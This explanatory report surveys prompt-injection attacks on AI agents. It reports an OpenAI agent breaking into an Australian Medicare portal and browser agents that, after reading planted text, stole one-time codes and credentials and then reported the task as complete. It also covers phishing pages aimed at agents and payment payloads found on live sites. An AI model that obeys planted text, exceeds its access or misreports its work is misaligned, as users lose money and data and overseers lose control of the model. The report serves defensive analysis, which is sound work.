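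Some features of the two cases do not apply to government services. Both attacks had to send data to an outside server, and an agency could run its case system without such a connection. Salesforce's form also accepted text from anyone, whereas a benefits applicant usually has to prove who they are. Someone who plants instructions in their own claim leaves evidence in a file under their own name. That should deter most people, but not a criminal using a stolen identity.

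An applicant may hide an instruction to get a better decision on their own case, as a job candidate might in a CV. Unlike the attackers in these demonstrations, they would not need any data to leave the agency, so a list of trusted addresses would not help. The harmful output would be the recommendation itself, sent to its intended recipient.

Schmitz and colleagues note that many countries legally restrict automated decisions by government, and the UK welfare department's promise that staff will decide follows the same principle. A payload then has to mislead an official as well as the agent. This gives less protection if the official reads only the agent's summary of the application, and an agency that adopted the agent to get through a backlog will be tempted to rely on the summary.

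### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The published accounts mention no planted text, so a documented case of such text hijacking an agent on a government portal is still missing.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

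Reports have differed on the date. Information Age puts the entry at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. It was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time, which is the date the prime minister gave, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also places the access in June. A separate incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, happened in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI found the Australian activity while reviewing its records after that incident, so accounts that give July have probably mixed up the two.

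OpenAI told Services Australia that its model got in "without a private account or password" by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. The agent was an outsider with no authority over the portal, so it was not a confused deputy. The server was the system that treated outside text as a command. Filters for planted text would have made no difference. Repairing the server might have stopped the agent, as might limits set by OpenAI on which websites an agent in training could reach.

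The damage seems to have been small. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the data consisted of aggregated statistics and that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data. He also said the system had not been "in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own notice that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

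DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported similar behaviour towards US government sites the day after the Australian case made the news there.

Services Australia learned of the entry only from an email OpenAI sent on 10 September, 12 weeks later. A hijacked agent with a valid login could be even harder to detect, because the portal would record an ordinary session by an authorised user.

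### Harm that a refund does not repair

A hijacked agent in a government service can alter a record on which later decisions depend. When a hijacked agent instead sends a user's money to a criminal, the loss is a specific sum, and repayment undoes most of the harm, although the bank and the customer may dispute who should bear the loss.

If planted text makes a citizen's agent report the wrong income when renewing a benefit claim, the declaration is still in the citizen's name. If the agency overpays, it may later demand the money back or suspect fraud, and the citizen will have to show that software supplied the figure. The obvious evidence, a valid login followed by a normal submission, would count against them. Proving an innocent explanation may take a long review, and IBTimes UK lists stress for claimants among the concerns about the reviews that the UK department is using AI to select.

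A changed payment address causes harm more slowly. One edit to the account or postal address on file can redirect every later payment, while the agency's records show that it has paid. A citizen might notice a missing monthly benefit within weeks, but could take much longer to notice a missing yearly tax refund. The address is easy to correct once someone finds the error, but recovering the money already sent is much like recovering it after bank fraud, except that the victim may have no other income in the meantime.

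Government procedures have the advantage of being slower than instant payments. An official may question a strange declaration before anyone acts on it, and a citizen can usually appeal against a decision. False declarations and changed addresses are therefore often reversible in principle, and the burden is mainly the time and proof needed to reverse them. Requiring the citizen's approval before the agent submits anything would also help, provided that they can see exactly what they are approving.

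Disclosure of a record is the hardest harm to undo, because no appeal can make a stranger forget a medical history or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. It also requires the least authority. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak needed only an agent that could read private records and had some way to send them out. Limiting an agent to read-only access works well for keeping money in a bank account, but it would not stop the agent from disclosing a citizen's file.

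## Web pages that redirect an agent in a logged-in browser

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak each worked within one organisation's software, but an agent in someone's browser can reach every site where that person is signed in. An attacker can therefore use a forum comment, or other text on an unrelated page, to affect the person's bank or benefits account.

### What the same-origin policy covers

Browsers have long had a rule called the *same-origin policy*, under which code on a page from one origin can't read pages from another. An origin is roughly one website (strictly, a combination of protocol, domain name and port number). If someone has their bank open in one tab and a recipe site in the next, the recipe site's code can't read their balance.

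The same-origin policy restricts code that websites supply, but it doesn't restrict the user, who can read an account number in one tab and paste it into another. A browser agent can do the same. It can read a recipe site, open the bank in the user's logged-in session, and type what it finds there into a third site. The information passes between sites through the model's input, so no page reads another and the browser has nothing to block.

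### Brave's demonstration on Comet

In July 2025, the browser company Brave found this weakness in Comet, a competing browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity. Brave was developing its own browser agent at the time. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit discussion and clicked a button to summarise the page. One of the comments contained a hidden payload.

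After the user's first click, the agent acted without further input from the user. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then started a login with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. The user was already signed in to Gmail, so the agent could open the mailbox and read the code. It posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them and take over the Perplexity account.

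The one-time code in the demonstration is relevant to banks, although no bank was involved. In Positive Security's test, a second proof of identity was the last barrier to emptying the business account. That barrier is much weaker if the code goes to a mailbox the agent can open. The agent in the demonstration could not have read a code sent only to a phone.

Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete a day later. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published its account the following week. Brave then added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the vulnerability with Brave's help, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both statements could be true, since a developer can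 block one attack without fixing the general weakness.

Brave's next findings suggest that this happened. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet also followed instructions written in images in text that a person could hardly see. Another browser, Fellou, showed some resistance to hidden text but followed visible instructions on a page when the user simply asked it to go there. They concluded that the problem affects the whole category of AI browsers.

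Brave competes with these products, so some caution is warranted, but others have found the same thing. The automated testing system *MUZZLE* found three attacks that crossed from one web application to another. About a year after the Comet report, the security company LayerX got six browser agents to fetch login details from a signed-in account on GitHub, where programmers store code, and pass them on. The login details were a harmless test file. The agents reported the job as completed without flagging a theft, according to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*.

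### Missing isolation, and a proposed rule

The security company Trail of Bits tested several such browsers and published its analysis, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, in January 2026. The analysis does not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. It divides the system into four zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. Each of the agent's tools, such as one for opening a page, moves data between zones.

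In the most serious attacks, text planted on one web page made the agent fetch private data from a site where the user was signed in and send it out. This worked because the agents' requests automatically carried the user's cookies. These attacks combine the three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out) across several websites.

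Trail of Bits compares this attack to *cross-site request forgery*, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site with the visitor's cookie attached. A hijacked agent is more useful to an attacker than a forged request because it also reads the other site's reply, which the same-origin policy would stop the malicious page from reading.

In one test, a page got the agent to sign the user in to the attacker's account. On a tax or benefits site, a user who didn't notice the switch might upload their own documents to that account.

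The simplest remedy is to run the agent in a separate browser without the user's cookies, similar to OpenAI's logged-out mode for Atlas. This protects accounts such as the user's bank account because the agent isn't logged in to them. Users could sign in there when a task requires it, though this would be somewhat inconvenient. Another option is to show users the exact text the model will receive, but Trail of Bits expects them to approve long documents without reading them.

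For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and count each attached file as a separate origin:

- With no origins on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With two or more, it may send none, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model.

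Ordinary software could enforce this no matter how persuasive the planted text was. In the Comet demonstration, the agent would have been confined to Reddit once it read the comment. But if a user attached an electricity bill and asked the agent to pay it, the agent couldn't open the bank's website, because the bill would already be on the list. The rule David C recommends has the same drawback.

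The proposal also doesn't stop attacks that stay within one site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a direct message containing a payload, and when the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent collected contact names or parts of other conversations. The agent could send these out through Instagram's chat, which has the same origin as the message. A note on a bank transfer likewise has the bank's origin. Under the proposed rule, an agent hijacked by such a note couldn't send the customer's data to another site, but it could still make a payment.

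### LoginTrap: a login the task did not need

These attacks all relied on the user already being signed in. An attacker can also try to get the agent to enter personal details on a fake login page. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works when the attacker controls the page but knows nothing about the user's task, the agent or the model behind it.

The researchers copied 80 real web pages from travel, service, information, shopping and entertainment sites. They took 1,175 ordinary tasks for those pages, such as finding or comparing information, from the existing Mind2Web collection. Each copy had an added pop-up that presented login as necessary to continue, with a login button and a close button. The login button led to a fake login page with fields for sensitive details. The researchers had given each agent invented details as background to its task, so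 that it had something to leak. Each run lasted at most five steps.

The first comparison tested four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with the same browser-control software, Browser-Use. On average, the agents clicked the false login button in 93 percent of tasks and entered sensitive details in 86 percent. The second comparison tested GPT-4o with Browser-Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. Depending on the software, the agent clicked the button in 84 to 94 percent of tasks and entered sensitive details in 68 to 89 percent, with an average of 79 percent for entering details.

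Agents that clicked but disclosed nothing typically left the form incomplete, stopped early or went back to the original task. The five-step limit may explain some of these cases. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most consistent at filling in the form after clicking, and Guo and colleagues suggest that being good at finishing tasks makes an agent more exposed to this attack. When they gave each page nine attempts, all 80 pages obtained details at least once from each of the four models.

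The setup favoured the attacker in some respects. Every run brought the agent to the false page, so the results don't measure how often an agent would reach one in ordinary use. The researchers also adapted the pop-up's wording to each page and screened it with GPT-4o beforehand. Newer models have since replaced the four tested. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested a different kind of attack, which uses persuasion to draw agents away from their task, and found much lower rates. Across six models, the attacks succeeded on 25 percent of tasks on average, from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1. LoginTrap's pop-up looks like a step towards finishing the task, which is probably partly why it works so much better.

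Guo and colleagues also tried adding defences to the task wording and the agent's standing instructions, and checking the agent's actions. They conclude that these measures reduce leakage but don't eliminate it, and give no figures showing which helped most.

*WebTrap* (2026) tested attacks disguised as further steps in a job and found that defences can also keep an agent from finishing the user's tasks. On long tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, a defence in the agent's standing instructions cut the share of completed attacks from 67 to 29 percent, but it also cut the share of user tasks the agent finished from 75 to 58 percent. In more than 90 percent of runs, the agent still took some steps towards the attacker's goal. Filters that removed parts of the page cut the share of successful attacks to 4 percent. With an agent that worked through files, the same filters stopped every attack,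 but the agent finished none of its tasks because the filters also removed the listings it needed to navigate.

Guo and colleagues recommend that an agent consider whether the user's task needs a login and sensitive details, as well as whether the page looks suspicious. The first check seems promising because an attacker who doesn't know the task will find it hard to write a pop-up that passes. It would still produce false alarms, since many legitimate sites require an account before showing prices.

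### How this compares with phishing of people

LoginTrap is phishing aimed at an agent. Guo and colleagues don't report testing the same pages on people, so their results can't show whether agents are easier to fool. Phishing an agent does differ from phishing a person in ways that affect how to protect against it.

Password managers already give people a partial defence, because they normally offer a saved password only at the web address where the user saved it. A copied page has a different address, however convincing it looks. Agents could have the same protection if the browser filled in the password and the model never saw it, as in Google's design for Chrome. The agents in LoginTrap had the details in their input and could type them anywhere. Earlier research cited by Guo and colleagues found that automatic filling could expose passwords without any action by the user. Automatic filling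 also does little to protect a date of birth or an income figure, because an agent that fills in forms has to be able to enter these on many different sites.

When an attacker emails a thousand people, some of them will notice the scam and warn the bank. Users of the same browser agent all rely on one model, so the attacker can test a malicious page on a copy of that model until it works. A person who enters a password on a fake site may also later remember that the page looked odd, while someone whose agent did so might see only a message that the task was complete, as in LayerX's test.

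### When the service itself writes the instructions

The attackers in these tests were outsiders who posted on someone else's site or copied it. The operator of a genuine service can also write instructions for the agents that use it, as the Chinese cloud computing company Alibaba Cloud did in late 2026. That case involved a command-line tool, which people and agents control with typed commands, rather than a web page.

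A developer was managing cloud services through an agent and Alibaba's official tool. After about an hour, requests to several services, including billing and identity, began to fail. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some of the replies contained a long text asking the agent for information that wasn't needed to answer the requests: the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools.

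The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. The company hasn't said whether it received any data. The developer checked that the replies came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, which suggests nobody had tampered with them on the way. Like a bank's web address, the certificate shows where the text came from but not whether an agent should follow it.

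On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud described the text as a security measure. It said that an agent's unusually high rate of requests had triggered a block, and that the questions were meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. It promised to use such countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of abuse, and to stop returning them as prompts. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the developer received the text even for a single request if it carried the official tool's identifying string. The Hacker News notes, however, that the earlier hour of heavy use might have caused the account to be flagged. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour.

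The questions were poorly targeted even as a security measure. Someone deliberately abusing a cloud service can tell their agent to ignore the questions, so the agents most likely to answer would belong to ordinary customers who hadn't thought to do that.

### Sellers that steer the user's agent

A company may also want to influence which product an agent recommends. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies a provider that can write only the text attached to its own product. The provider knows nothing about the user, but the user's agent can read the user's notes or earlier conversations. The provider therefore injects text that instructs the agent to keep the product at the centre of its advice, connect it with the user's circumstances and offer help with the next steps.

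The test used invented shopping, travel, software and workplace decisions, each with three options that met the user's basic requirements. Six language models played the users, and GPT-5 was the assistant in three different agent systems. For each combination, the researchers ran 144 cases twice, once with neutral text and once with the injected text. They counted a success only when the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's product.

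| Agent system | Chose the product, neutral text | Chose the product, injected text | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The share rose in all 18 combinations of system and simulated user. In one case, the product was software for controlling access to web services, the most expensive option and the weakest on several points. The assistant advised against it when given neutral text, but when given the injected text it recommended the product, matched its features to the user's setup and offered to prepare the configuration, and the simulated user accepted.

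The personal connection had the largest effect. When GPT-5 also played the user, adding this connection to a bare instruction to favour the product raised acceptance by 36, 17 and 5 points in the three systems. Adding only the offer of further help did not raise acceptance in any of them. Wang and colleagues also replayed 43 pairs of proposals to the simulated user. It accepted 61 percent of the longer versions without the personal connection and 91 percent of the shorter ones with an accurate connection. It accepted none of the proposals that described a setup the user didn't need.

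In a smaller test of 25 longer conversations, a provider wanted the user to do something, such as attend an event or allow a testimonial to be published. The number of conversations in which the user agreed in full rose from two (8 percent) to six (24 percent). All of these users were language models, and the rates may be quite different for people, who might be more stubborn or pay less attention.

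This kind of steering would be hard to catch with the usual controls, because the assistant stayed within its permissions, the private data did not have to reach the provider, the facts about the product were unchanged and the user made the final choice. Asking for the user's approval doesn't help much if the assistant's advice is already slanted. A customer whose agent compares savings accounts on several banks' websites would face the same risk if one of the banks wrote such text, although nobody has reported a bank doing so.

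### What an operator may tell a visiting agent

Operators have good reasons to address agents. A bank might want agents to leave payments to the account holder, and a government site might want them to slow down. But Wang and colleagues point out that permission to publish content about a product does not include authority to direct the user's agent. On this view, the operator decides what its service offers and on what terms, and the user decides the task and what to reveal for it.

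Alibaba Cloud was therefore entitled to slow down or block the developer's agent, and to ask the developer to explain the traffic. It overstepped by asking the agent instead, and by requesting things the service didn't need, even if its purpose was honest.

An agent could apply the same distinction by asking what complying would change. A site's rule usually narrows what the agent does on that site, while an attempt to redirect the agent usually adds something the user didn't ask for, such as a new recipient for their data or a visit to another site. Obeying a false restriction often does nothing worse than make the task fail, but obeying a false command can lose the user money or expose their private information. An agent could therefore reasonably accept most restrictions from text it can't verify and ask the user about any additions. Some restrictions aren't safe to accept, though, because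 a fraudster could plant one that keeps agents from mentioning a certain payment.

LoginTrap's pop-up is harder for an agent to handle because it looks like a normal requirement for entering the site. The agent has to check the web address and whether the task needs a login. The sellers in Wang's study are even harder to handle because they ask for a recommendation, which the agent was going to give anyway. The best it can do is treat their text as a claim by an interested party and compare the products on their published features.

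All of these checks share a weakness if a language model carries them out, because the text it is judging may be manipulating it. Sites could reduce the problem by publishing their rules in a fixed format that ordinary software reads before the model sees the page. Many sites already have a robots.txt file that tells search engines which pages to skip. In a fixed format, a field for maximum requests per minute can hold only a number, so nobody can use it to ask for an email address.

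Alibaba Cloud already had a more open way to recognise agents. When a customer turns on the setting described in Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode*, the tool identifies the caller as an agent and returns output that is easier for programs to read. Permissions don't change. Abusers would leave the setting off, so it wouldn't expose them, but it lets the company count and troubleshoot agent traffic without questioning anyone's agent.

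A fixed format would still leave the rest of each page as free text. Developers could train agents to ignore rules that appear outside that format, but as with role labels, this defense would depend on the model.

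## Payment instructions planted on live websites, and whether they pay

LoginTrap's pages and the Reddit comment that redirected Comet were researchers' tests. In 2026 several groups searched the live web for text that other people had planted for AI systems to read. They found thousands of examples, including a few with instructions for agents to pay someone. None of the groups documented a payment by a real user's agent.

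### How much planted text there is

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest search for injections. It covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, including 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Software searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Because such phrases also appear in tutorials, code samples and articles about prompt injection, two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

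About eight pages in a million contained one, though the true rate is probably higher because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. The researchers found another 3,300 or so through Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected servers.

Most of the injections were copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of the combined total. One common template is a request for the AI to give random numbers, and another, found on 1,018 hosts, is a request to repeat a fixed text forever.

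Site operators wrote 81 percent of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18 percent were in material that outsiders place on a platform, such as job postings. Only 220, or about 2 percent, came from people commenting or posting on someone else's site.

Common Crawl doesn't collect pages behind a login, so no scan of it can count the payloads that outsiders put in bank or benefits accounts, for example through a payment note or a benefits form. These figures therefore don't show that such attacks are rare.

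### Pranks, promotion and fraud

In April 2026 Google reported that it had scanned several Common Crawl editions, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and had people check the results. Most of what it found was fairly harmless. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, some told them to add context to a summary, and others tried to keep AI systems away. Businesses planted text asking assistants to recommend them over their competitors.

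Google also found some attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly by individuals who seemed to be experimenting or joking. It did not list payment fraud as a category. Malicious detections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the number of additional detections may be small.

Khodayari and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 15,387 injections they counted from all sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

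In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had published a more alarming account, *Fooling AI Agents*, based on the company's own monitoring of web traffic. It described 12 cases and rated them by the harm they would do if they worked, so an order to delete a database is "critical" even if it is a single line on a website and no agent has ever obeyed it. The largest category, with 28.6 percent of detections, was text meant to make an AI produce something irrelevant, such as a recipe. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 percent, and attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5 percent.

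Some of the moderation cases are real fraud. A page selling supposed military glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it as an advertisement. The people who saw the advertisement and bought the glasses would lose money, not the AI. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had worked against an advertising system in use.

Search manipulation can serve fraud in a similar way. The security company Zscaler found a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Text on the page told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (covered by Mascellino, 2026), Zscaler reports testing the page on 26 models. No model accepted the fake when it could also see the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it saw it among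 other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the fake page alone.

This suggests that bank customers can reduce the risk by having their agent start from a saved address. An agent that has to find the bank through a search is much easier to send to a false one.

### Requests for money

Four of Unit 42's 12 cases were attempts to make an agent spend money: signing its user up for a paid software plan, donating through a link at the payment company Stripe, buying running shoes, and sending $5,000 to a PayPal account.

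Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in April, describes ten payloads that the security company Forcepoint found by searching live sites for common injection phrases. Two were requests for money. One contained a donation link, and the other was the same $5,000 request on the same site that Unit 42 had reported a month earlier.

The $5,000 payload gave an exact amount and exact steps, so Sewani concluded that its author meant agents to carry it out immediately and was not just probing. These details show what the author wanted an agent to do, but a prankster could have written them as easily as a thief. The sum is also a poor choice for a theft, because a $5,000 payment is far more likely than a small one to exceed a limit or alarm the account's owner, and it would go to a named PayPal account that PayPal can freeze.

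Sewani also argued that similar payloads on different sites suggest organised tooling. The templates that Khodayari and colleagues counted suggest a simpler explanation, at least for most of the repetition: people copy these texts from one another, including ones that earn no money, such as requests for random numbers.

The other campaign Zscaler described looks much more like a business. The attacker made a page of fake documentation for a software library and manipulated search results so that programmers or their agents would find it when looking for help with an error. Text planted on the page presented buying a $3 developer licence as the normal fix. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about the same amount in ether, a cryptocurrency. After an ether payment, the page displayed a fake licence key.

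Like LoginTrap's pop-up, the request is small and fits the job the agent is already doing. Human visitors to the page see the same payment options, so the attacker can earn money even if no agent pays.

Zscaler traced the page to ten GitHub repositories, each linked to a similar site. One site's name suggests an authority that issues travel permits, and its repository's name suggests a tool for visa applications. Zscaler didn't describe what that site asks for, but someone whose agent was arranging a visa would expect to pay a fee. Another of the repositories is linked to the running-shoe site from Unit 42's report, so the three companies' findings overlap, and adding them up would exaggerate the number of separate attackers.

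To see whether the $3 request worked, Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, and ran it with each of the 26 models in a closed test environment with no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of them: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models. Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit, to measure the greatest possible exposure. The results show that some agents will pay if they are free to spend, but not that any such agent has visited the page outside the test, so Zscaler goes too far in calling them "measurable real-world impact".

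Khodayari and colleagues found that models less often obeyed the kind of injections they had collected. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise a web page. Smaller models obeyed in up to 8 percent of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. The models had no way to pay while summarising, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an agent with a payment tool would use it.

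### Attempts, but no known theft

The wallet in the $3 campaign that Zscaler reported had received payments, but no evidence links them to an AI agent. The payments were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the same address in earlier attacks.

Card payments to the attacker would not show up in any public record. A user might never notice a $3 charge, or might mistake it for a real licence fee. So the lack of confirmed losses is fairly good evidence against large thefts but weak evidence against small ones.

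The security company Darktrace wrote in May 2026, in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise*, that prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims so far. That count includes every kind of harm, not just payments.

Criminals appear to be preparing for such attacks. *Notes from Underground*, a July report by the security company Proofpoint, describes sellers on closed criminal forums advertising tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing payloads. Prices start around $150 a month. The examples Proofpoint reproduced are all designed to steal data, such as spreadsheets and passwords, and none includes an instruction to make a payment.

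Proofpoint described the techniques as still experimental and speculated that criminals have little reason to switch to them while deceiving people works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill's (2026) summary for the trade site eSecurity Planet, adds that Proofpoint had not established that anyone was exploiting the techniques widely. A seller's advertisement to criminals doesn't show that the buyers make money from victims.

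In November 2026, CERT-In, India's government computer emergency team, warned that attackers using AI had caused losses through unauthorised payments at financial firms and at technology companies that handle government-linked payments. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers changed business records or approval relationships and then let the normal payment process run, which is a different kind of attack from planting payment instructions on a website.

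In that account, the attackers used AI to help them find weaknesses and break in. The Hacker News doesn't mention planted text or a victim's own agent. The case is still a warning for anyone designing a payment agent, because it shows that an attacker who can alter a trusted record doesn't need to attack the payment system. An agent that takes bank details from an invoice is already relying on a record that a stranger wrote.

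### Why stolen logins rarely made anyone rich

Criminals have been getting into other people's bank accounts for decades, and most of them seem to have earned little from it. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research argued this in *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), which compares phishing to grazing on common land. Each phisher gains by sending more messages, but the supply of people who will fall for them recovers slowly, so the phishers together use it up. The situation settles only when the average phisher earns no more than they could by doing something else.

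Herley and Florêncio estimate that phishers earn hundreds of dollars a year rather than thousands, according to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*. Herley told the publication that automation lowers those earnings because it lets less skilled people take up phishing.

Planted payloads probably have the same problem, since anyone can copy one from a web page. The number of vulnerable agents may also fall faster than the number of gullible people, because when a developer trains a model to resist a trick, every user of that model is protected at once. Until then, a trick that works on a popular model works against everyone who uses it.

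Scammers who deal with their victims personally have to choose them carefully. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley explained why emails about a fortune in Africa are so implausible. Sending them costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence, which is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story discourages nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay.

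Herley's scammers put off doubtful targets mainly to avoid wasted correspondence. A planted payload requires no correspondence, so the attacker loses nothing when an agent refuses it. Attackers still benefit from attracting the right agents, though. The false documentation Zscaler describes draws agents working for programmers, some of which may be able to buy software, whereas a payload on a random blog will mostly reach agents that can only read and summarise.

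The hardest part of bank fraud is moving the money irreversibly once the criminal has access. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, start from Regulation E, a US rule that guarantees consumers get their money back when someone steals their bank password. Victims can always disown a transfer made with a stolen password, and the bank can reverse it, so the thief has to turn it into a transfer that nobody can reverse.

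*Money mules* are people who receive stolen money and send it on, often without knowing that they are helping a criminal. Suppose a thief moves $2,000 from a victim's account to a mule who believes the job is to process payments for a company. The mule keeps a commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible method. When the bank later reverses the first transfer, the mule has to cover the loss. Florêncio and Herley point out in *Phishing and Money Mules* that the thief has in effect stolen the mule's money. They conclude that recruiting mules, not stealing passwords, is the bottleneck in online fraud. In a talk, *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, Herley adds that the underground markets for stolen credentials are not thriving.

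Hijacking agents may give criminals another way to start transfers when they already have plenty. A payload can start a transfer, but it doesn't help the attacker keep the money.

One weak point in this argument is cryptocurrency. Nobody can reverse a payment in ether, so a thief who gets an agent to make one doesn't need a money mule. This is probably why the Zscaler page offered ether alongside card payment, and it makes agents that control a cryptocurrency wallet better targets than agents with a bank login.

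The other is that a hijacked agent may resemble a deceived employee more than a stolen password. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 lists about 193,000 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with reported losses of $70 million. It also lists about 21,000 complaints of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a supplier or an executive and gets an employee to send a payment. Those losses came to $2.8 billion, or around $130,000 per complaint against about $360 for phishing. (The comparison flatters phishing's victims somewhat, because phishing is often the first step in another crime, and the loss may then appear under that crime instead.)

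An employee tricked into paying a fraudster has authority to pay, and the payment looks normal to the bank. The same would be true of an AI agent that paid a false invoice for a company. The company's chance of recovering the money would depend partly on whether the law treats the agent's payment as authorised.

### The expected profit from one agent

These considerations fit into a short formula for an attacker's average profit per agent that the attack reaches:

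**expected profit = p × k × V − c**

Here *p* is the chance the agent reads the payload and obeys it, *k* is the chance the attacker keeps the money, *V* is the amount, and *c* is the cost of reaching one agent. Only agents with payment authority can obey, so *p* also depends on how many agents have it.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the agents reading a page can pay without asking anyone, and that 1 in 10 of those follows the payload's instructions. Then *p* is 0.001. Each payment is $200, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of keeping it, and attracting one agent costs 2 cents. The expected revenue per agent is 0.001 × 0.5 × $200, or 10 cents. That leaves an expected profit of 8 cents per agent, or $8,000 if 100,000 agents read the page.

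Now consider three controls:

- A *payee delay* holds the first payment to any new recipient for a day and notifies the customer. Suppose this cuts the attacker's chance of keeping the money from 50 to 10 percent.
- A *spending cap* limits the agent to $20.
- A *confirmation gate* applies to every payment. Suppose people wrongly approve 1 in 20 of the malicious ones, so that *p* falls from 0.001 to 0.00005.

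The table gives the results in cents per agent. The last column repeats the calculation for an attacker who pays a tenth of a cent to reach each agent.

| Control | Expected takings | Profit if reaching an agent costs 2 cents | Profit if it costs 0.1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 9.9 |
| Payee delay | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Spending cap | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Confirmation gate | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
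| All three | 0.01 | −1.99 | −0.09 |

At 2 cents per agent, any one of the controls removes the profit. At a tenth of a cent, no single control does, but all three together do. The delay divides the takings by 5, the cap by 10 and the gate by 20, so together they divide the takings by 1,000.

The combined effect would be smaller, since the controls influence one another. People are more likely to approve a $20 payment than a $200 one, and less likely to dispute it afterwards. The cap also has to limit total payments over a period, such as a day or a month. If it applied only to single payments, an attacker could request ten payments of $20.

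The confirmation gate is the least certain of the three because it depends on how carefully users check each payment. If they approved half of the malicious payments instead of 1 in 20, the attacker's expected takings would be 5 cents, and the attack would be profitable again at either cost. A gate also takes users' time on every legitimate payment, while a cap or a delay on new payees doesn't affect most routine bills.

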